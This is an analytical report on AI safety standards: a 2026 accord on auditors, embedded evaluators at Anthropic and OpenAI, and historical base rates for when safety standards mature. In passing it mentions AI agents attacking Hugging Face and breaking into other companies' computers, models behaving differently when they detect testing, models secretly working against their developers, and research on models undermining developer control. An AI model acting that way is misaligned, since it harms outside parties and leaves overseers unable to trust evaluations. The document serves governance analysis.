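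A government task force began work in mid-October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each company is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls (White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

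Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting still added weight to the agreement. The order of the dates is odd because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. Those standards will also be internal, so they may differ among the six companies.

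The US steamboat act of 1838 had much the same defect, because it required inspections but set no criteria for them. The accord is better in one respect, since the companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The shared avionics standard began with a similar committee, though aviation regulators took part from early on and could refuse to approve an aircraft.

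### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories had already promised to give outside evaluators access. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on 12 September, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

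On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give this access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees received company equipment and office space and could use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, which *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) treats as the most important term, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

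That exception greatly affected METR's first major report under close access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

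A committee of the British Parliament asked for the full text on 27 November. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused by letter on 4 December. White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. Byrne (2026) agreed that there was a case for not publishing commercial secrets, but saw no reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

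On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had chosen four outside groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of the groups published their terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.

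| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Described as employee-like, with internal tools | Training, testing and internal use of models, within agreed limits | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | May explain publicly what limits it worked under | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

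Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, including the material on internal-only models. The public won't see that material, although those models may be the company's most capable and least restricted.

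In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. It also said that no standards exist for this kind of evaluation and it hoped to help establish best practices.

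On the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, Transluce's six weeks are about as long as a level 1 audit, although the safety case documents belong to level 2. METR's position at Anthropic looks like level 2 with some features of level 3, but not full level 3, because METR has no authority to examine whatever it likes if the company objects. Brundage and colleagues' forecast that level 2 would become feasible during 2026 seems to have been about right.

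### No rules for the auditors

The accord calls for an independent auditor but does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might have helped design the controls it checks, or accept a scope that omits the main risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, adds that careful firms need protection from careless ones that undercut them.

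Both complaints about the accord are correct, although they come from people who sell audits and would gain from rules that favour established firms. If a level 1 audit costs an estimated $300,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million, and either satisfies the accord, a company that wants only to comply can save $700,000 by choosing the weaker one. A similar concern led the Federation of American Scientists to propose an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Its *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run or on assessors that they select. Steamboat inspectors after 1838 likewise earned their income from fees paid by the boat owners.

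Evaluators have tried to write their own rules. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluator groups that published a standard called AEF-1 on 4 December 2025. The standard sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation and includes a checklist. In September 2026 the forum followed it with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the companies, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

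The strictness of AEF-1 is disputed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its employment check misses people who recently worked for an AI company or have a job offer from one, and that it lets donors to evaluators hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. AEF-1 also can't remove the fear that an evaluator will be denied access next time if it writes a critical report. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, applies the same objection to METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors could not work under such conditions and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

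The comparison with accountants is fair, but aviation gives a reason for caution. The FAA's reliance on manufacturers' own engineers, who knew the systems well, worked for decades before it failed on the 737 MAX. Few people outside the leading AI companies know enough to evaluate their models, and strict rules on past employment would exclude many of those who do. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, public accreditation, and a government-backed body that audits the auditors. The EU's code requires qualified evaluators, and its AI Office held a workshop on what "qualified" and "independent" should mean. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on that workshop.

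### The four tests of a mature standard

General-purpose AI partly meets two of the four tests of a mature standard and fails the other two.

**The criterion of covering the whole life cycle is partly met.** The EU code and the accord both apply during training as well as after release, but practice has lagged behind. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. The autumn's agreements give some evaluators earlier access, but these agreements are pilots at two companies.

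**The requirement that safety demands scale with possible harm is partly met.** Company frameworks do this through capability thresholds. The laws use the amount of calculation in training, which is easy to count but a cruder measure of danger. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. If the calculation needed to train an equally capable model halved each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations today would need about 1.3 × 10^25 in three years. It would be just as dangerous but fall well below California's threshold.

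**General-purpose AI has no safety objectives that an outsider can check.** A certifier can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, and a reader can check an evaluator against AEF-1, but neither document sets objectives for the safety of a model. The companies have agreed to make sure that models don't enter other systems "in unexpected ways", but an auditor verifying this has no agreed list of tests, required number of trials or pass mark. DO-178B, by contrast, gives reviewers a list of objectives to check.

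The methods for such a list are still developing. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), government institutes from ten members, including the United States, Britain and the EU, completed their first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026 but were still discussing how to evaluate agents. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also found many open questions about the science of testing. The redactions in METR's report are a separate obstacle, because even a good test can't convince people who aren't allowed to see the result.

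**The criterion of acceptance by regulators or buyers across the industry has not been met.** Leading companies now broadly accept that outsiders should examine their models, which few accepted in practice when ChatGPT appeared. But they have not agreed on what the examination must show. Meta declined to sign the EU code in July 2025, and xAI signed only its safety chapter. The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. California and New York require each developer to publish its own framework, so even full compliance with both laws would not remove the differences between companies.

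## What the past delays imply for AI

General-purpose AI had been on sale for about six years by December 2026 without a mature standard. Each of the five older technologies took at least 14 years to get one, so AI is not yet late by comparison. These five cases give a base rate for how long standards take, but a very imprecise one.

### The five delays side by side

| Technology | First commercial use | Years to first guidance | Range | Years to mature standard | Range |
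|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam boilers | About 1800 | 36 (1836) | −4 to 36 | 115 (1915) | 75 to 123 |
| Avionics software | About 1978 | 4 (1982) | −6 to 12 | 14 (1992) | 4 to 22 |
| Industrial control | 1969 | 12 (1981) | 1 to 18 | 31 (2000) | 20 to 36 |
| Medical device software | 1972 | 19 (1991) | 6 to 20 | 34 (2006) | 21 to 36 |
| Automotive electronics | 1977 | 17 (1994) | 7 to 17 | 34 (2011) | 24 to 41 |
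| General-purpose AI | 2020 | 4 (2024) | −1 to 5 | None after 6 | |

Each range comes from moving either the start or end date to another defensible date, such as starting the count for avionics at the Airbus A320 or ending the count for cars at the second edition of ISO 26262. A negative number means guidance came out before the later start date.

The median delay for the five older technologies was 17 years to first guidance and 34 to maturity. The maturity ranges for industrial control, medical devices and cars overlap almost completely, so the order of those three means little. Avionics was faster than those three and boilers were slower, for nearly any choice of dates.

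### Two ways to project the delays

The simplest projection adds the past delays to AI's starting date. The date comparable to those used for the other technologies is 2020, when general-purpose AI was first used commercially, but most people first encountered it through ChatGPT in November 2022.

| Past delay to maturity | Counted from GPT-3, 2020 | Counted from ChatGPT, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
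| Shortest: avionics, 14 years | 2034 | 2036 |
| Median: 34 years | 2054 | 2056 |
| Longest: boilers, 115 years | 2135 | 2137 |

The first row depends on which avionics standard counts as mature. If it is DO-178A of 1985, the shortest delay is 7 years and the date in the last column becomes 2029. Leaving out boilers lowers the median only slightly, from 34 years to 32.5.

A second projection starts from the 2024 NIST profile, because AI already has its first guidance. Going from first guidance to maturity took 10 years for avionics, 15 for medical devices, 17 for cars, 19 for industrial control and 79 for boilers. Adding these times to 2024 gives a projected maturity date of 2034 at the earliest, 2041 at the median and 2103 at the latest.

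The second median is 15 years earlier than the first, although both use the same five histories. The second method uses more of what is known about AI, but it assumes that NIST's profile was as useful a start as the older documents. This is doubtful, because the FDA's 1991 guidance set out the documents reviewers should expect for each device, while NIST's profile suggests actions and lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

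### How little five cases can say

If AI's delay comes from the same process as the other five, it is equally likely to rank anywhere from shortest to longest among the six. It therefore has a 1 in 6 chance of being the shortest, which would mean a mature standard before 2036, counting from ChatGPT's release. It has the same chance of being the longest.

By the same reasoning, five cases give only a rough estimate of the typical delay. Each case has an even chance of falling above or below the true median for all such technologies. The range from 14 to 115 years excludes that median only if all five cases fall on the same side of it, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 16. One can therefore be about 94 per cent confident that the true median is between 14 and 115 years, but that range is too wide to be much use in planning a budget or a law.

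These figures assume exchangeability, which means that someone who knew only the names of the six technologies would have no reason to expect AI's delay to be shorter or longer than the rest. Few people who follow AI would accept that assumption, though they disagree about whether AI's delay will be shorter or longer.

The five cases are also not independent, because carmakers adapted the industrial standard and the same few researchers advised several industries. If the five cases provide only as much information as three independent ones, the chance that AI's delay is the shortest rises from 1 in 6 to 1 in 4.

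The years that have already passed lower the chance of a record by an amount that depends on how likely a standard was to mature that early. If the 1 in 6 is spread evenly over the first 14 years, each year accounts for 1/84. Four years have passed since ChatGPT, which leaves 10/84 out of a remaining 80/84, or 1 in 8. Counting six years from GPT-3 leaves about 1 in 10. But if no committee could have finished within six years, the chance is still 1 in 6.

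### The technologies missing from the sample

All five technologies eventually got mature standards, so the projections leave out the possibility that AI never gets one. Companies have sold software to households since the late 1970s, and most of it still has no mature safety assurance standard. If the reference class also included five kinds of consumer software that had each gone 45 years without one, the median delay would be at least 45 years, and AI's chance of having the shortest delay would fall to 1 in 11.

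Word processors have no safety standard because they don't kill people, which is a good reason to leave them out of the comparison. AI is harder to classify. The same chatbot can suggest a recipe and a dose of medicine, and its developer sells it much as companies sell other consumer software. If regulators also treat it as consumer software, it could go without a mature standard indefinitely.

Genetic engineering had safety guidelines about six years before its first commercial product. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some worried that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume with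 precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines based on this agreement in June 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment. The first commercial product, human insulin made by bacteria, reached the market in 1982.

If the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA count as a mature standard, the shortest delay in the sample is −6 years, and the chance that the next technology takes less than 14 years rises from 1 in 6 to 2 in 7. They may not count, because they told laboratories how to contain experiments, not how to show that a product was safe, and they applied only to research at institutions that took NIH money. Berg's group also had unusual advantages, since the experiments took place in a few laboratories, the government paid for many of the experiments, and no company had a product to protect.

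Allowing for both kinds of missing case should make a forecast for AI somewhat later. General-purpose AI as a whole has been on sale for six years, so its delay must be at least that long. It can no longer get early rules like those for DNA research, but it could still turn out like consumer software. Early rules remain possible for kinds of AI that nobody has yet released.

### Reasons to expect a faster standard

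AI committees can copy from older industries, as the car and medical device committees did. The car committee took about seven years and the medical device committee about five. At those speeds, an AI committee that started in 2027 would finish between 2032 and 2034.

It is less certain how much of the older standards can apply to AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* compares international risk management standards with AI companies' own frameworks. It finds that the standards have a mature vocabulary and structure that industries have applied for decades, but that they are often abstract and too slow to change for frontier AI. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's requirements can carry over to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but not to the system itself. A complete and consistent set of rules for a chatbot would be useful,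 but it wouldn't show that the chatbot follows them.

Copying standards also brings in old assumptions. Leveson writes in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old, and certification still assumes that losses come from failed components. She cites a Royal Air Force Nimrod that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The accident report concluded that those responsible for assurance had focused on showing that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for unsafe features in its design. A borrowed AI standard could pass all four tests of maturity and still encourage the same mistake.

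Political attention is a second reason for optimism. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four, partly by setting clearer deadlines (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, describes urgent industry demand for faster standards and mentions NIST's "Zero Drafts", early texts that committees can start from.

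Attention to AI has not sped up its safety standards very much so far. Europe's AI standards missed their April 2025 deadline even though a law depended on them. Deadlines put pressure on a committee but don't give it a method it lacks. The EU has since amended the law, which will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

The older industries also had no AI to help with assurance. Much of that work is tracing requirements to tests, checking documents against each other and looking for gaps in an argument, and language models can do a good deal of it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe a US military research programme that automatically fed evidence into assurance cases, a broader form of safety case. They concluded that much more automation was feasible, although some of the programme's tools were immature.

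Deciding what to measure is harder to automate. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore speed up collecting evidence more than choosing which evidence to collect, which is where AI standards are weakest.

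Using AI to assure AI also requires some way to check the AI doing the assuring. Joshua Clymer, a researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, suggests a chain in which people first establish that one system is trustworthy on a limited set of tasks, then let it help to build and check a more capable one, and so on. Clymer thinks this could justify more than 90 per cent confidence in the final system. However, the chance of a failure somewhere in the chain grows with each step. If each of ten steps were 99 per cent reliable and failed independently, the whole chain would be about 90 per cent reliable, far below what regulators require of an aircraft.

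### Reasons to expect a slower one

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical software for decades, divided the engineering of such systems into eight steps and considered which of them work for AI. In the table, an autopilot is the example of a conventional system.

| Step | For an autopilot | For a general-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the surroundings | Aircraft, weather, sensors and crew | The developer doesn't know where customers will use it |
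| 2. State what the system must do | For example, hold a set altitude | Nearly anything a user may ask |
| 3. Find the hazards | The nose drops without a command | They differ from one use to the next |
| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | Nobody has agreed on a tolerable rate of harm |
| 5. Check that these cover the hazards | Repeat until no new hazard appears | Impossible until someone completes steps 1 to 4 |
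| 6. Specify how the system works | A written design | Training produces the behaviour |
| 7. Verify the system | Reviews, analysis and tests | Mostly tests of sample behaviour |
| 8. Argue that it is safe to use | An argument that draws on all the other steps | An argument with most of its support missing |

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, steps 6 and 7 are difficult for anything that uses machine learning, and a general-purpose model has difficulties with the first five as well. Aircraft makers have become very good at step 7 but still have accidents because of step 5, whereas AI developers have trouble with both steps.

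Bloomfield and Rushby think the usual tests of AI models, such as "red-teaming", in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, give very low confidence. More of the same testing would not solve this, because a critical system may need to be thousands of times more reliable than an everyday one, which requires different methods. They also criticise developers for correcting a model mainly by adjusting the model itself, which they say "resembles the fox guarding the henhouse".

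Bloomfield and Rushby find several things worth carrying over to AI, including the guard, a simpler program that checks what a complicated one does. For example, if an AI agent pays a company's bills, an ordinary program can block any payment above a set amount or to an unknown account. Engineers can assure the blocking program with existing methods, whatever the model does. A guard works when checking an answer is easier than producing it, so it would help less with an agent that gives medical advice.

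The past cases also suggest studying representative uses of a model in detail, since its safety depends on where people use it. The FAA certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of them. If AI followed this pattern, standards could mature separately for hospitals, banks and power stations, so a single date for "AI assurance" would mean little.

Step 4 is partly a political problem. Aviation regulators could derive their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours from an accident record. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certification for AI, notes that many new uses of AI have no such record and no public agreement on an acceptable failure rate. It also notes that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable rate, and that current AI standards deal almost entirely with process. DO-178B also deals almost entirely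 with process, but it is applied under aviation's numerical limit.

People also disagree about what to measure. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses clinical trials and civil aviation as models for AI but calls both analogies imperfect, because people agree less about the aim of an AI evaluation than about a clinical outcome or an airworthiness standard. Doctors in a drug trial can usually count the patients who recover, but two evaluators can study the same chatbot and reach different results because they disagree about what counts as a dangerous answer.

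### Ten doublings in one drafting cycle

AI may also change faster than committees can write standards for it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' 2026 paper for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimates that the time horizon of AI models on largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. By November 2026, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours.

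An older ISO planning guide gives committees three years by default to develop a standard, or two on an accelerated track. Three years is 36 months, or ten doublings, which would multiply the horizon by 1,024. If the trend held, a committee that began when models could do 27-hour tasks would publish its standard when they could do tasks of about 27,600 hours, roughly 14 years of full-time work. IEC 61508 took fifteen years to write, which would be 50 doublings, too many to extrapolate sensibly.

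The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, so a three-year cycle would still span about 9 to 11 doublings. The horizons were less certain, and one plausible kind of error would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

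How well the trend describes everyday work is less clear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google. One projection put the length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. The comparison uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less. But even if task length took a year to double, it would grow eightfold during a three-year cycle.

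Fast progress does not always make a standard obsolete. DO-178B remained current for about 19 years, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than nine times, roughly once every two years. It lasted because its objectives did not depend on processor speed, and because an autopilot in 2011 still had a written specification.

Some parts of an AI standard could last in the same way, such as rules on who may approve a release or how evaluators report their results. The parts that list dangerous abilities and tests for them would become outdated much faster. As AI becomes more capable, it also creates new hazards, as when chatbots became agents that could break into other companies' computers. A faster processor mostly ran the same autopilot with time to spare.

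### Whether years are the right unit

Calendar years are a good measure of work that people do at human speed. Under ISO's planning guide, a draft passes only if two-thirds of the participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. An AI model could write the draft in an afternoon, but national committees would still have to read it, consult their companies and resolve their disagreements.

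Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make this argument about society in general. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, the past delays are a better guide to AI than its pace of improvement suggests, because committees, regulators and companies have not changed as much as the technology.

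They do not treat such limits as fixed, though, and ask how drug testing could become faster. Standards bodies can also ask how to work faster, and the European proposal is one attempt at an answer. At METR's rate, cutting the average from six years to four would reduce the number of doublings during drafting from 20 to about 13. That would help, but the standard would still describe models that had long been out of date.

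Doublings of the time horizon are therefore a better unit for how long a standard's text stays current. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots, recommends adjusting policy when a measurement crosses a threshold rather than after disruption has set in. A standards committee could likewise reopen its list of tests each time the time horizon grows tenfold, which would take about a year at METR's rate. The committee would then need a permanent staff, since few unpaid engineers could rewrite a standard every year.

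AI can accumulate hours of use faster than past technologies did. If 100 million people used one model for ten minutes a day, they would reach the three billion failure-free hours needed to support aviation's limit in about six months. Airliners took decades to accumulate comparable experience. But the developer would have to leave the model unchanged for those six months, and someone would have to notice every serious failure, including wrong medical answers that users never reported.

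### Whether a standard could mature without a disaster

Avionics and cars both reached mature standards without a disaster forcing them to, so AI could too. But in both industries, a regulator or a large buyer could reject a product. In the United States and Europe, no regulator has to approve a general-purpose model before it goes on sale, and most of its users are too small to demand evidence from the developer.

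Large customers and insurers could take on this role. Governments, banks and hospitals could agree to buy only from developers that provide the same evidence, as carmakers did with their suppliers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that a standard insurers can rely on must reduce harm and cover a product from design through monitoring in use. Insurers would need loss data to know whether a standard reduces harm, and a stream of small incidents might supply it, as it did for boilers.

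A disaster would probably speed up legislation more than it sped up the method, as happened with the steamboat act of 1838.

Waiting for an accident also makes no sense for the most extreme risks. Clymer points out that developers cannot repeatedly build a superintelligent system capable of taking control, misjudge the danger, and try again. For such systems, the evidence would have to come before any accident, as it did with DNA research. Aviation offers little precedent because its engineers learned from decades of crashes that each killed a limited number of people.

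### What forecasters have said

Most published forecasts address narrower questions than when a mature standard will exist. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) says only that safety evaluations and standards take "many years" and that generative AI is at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the two most demanding kinds of audit were not yet feasible, and outlined research to make them feasible. Even after an audit becomes feasible, an industry can take a long time to agree on what the audit should require.

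The most specific forecasts concern safety cases for extreme risks. Clymer doubts that companies will give high assurance against extinction-level threats from far more capable AI within the next five years. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, thinks companies are unlikely within four years to achieve the necessary computer security or to deal well enough with models that secretly work against their developers. Other researchers quoted there think rudimentary safety cases are already possible for existing models.

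These forecasts are more optimistic than the base rate but consistent with it. A safety case is one developer's argument about one system, while a standard requires agreement across an industry on what such arguments must contain. If the first convincing safety cases appeared in 2031 and agreement then took as long as ISO 26262 took from outline to publication, the standard would arrive in 2038, two years after the earliest date in ChatGPT's projection and 18 years before the median.
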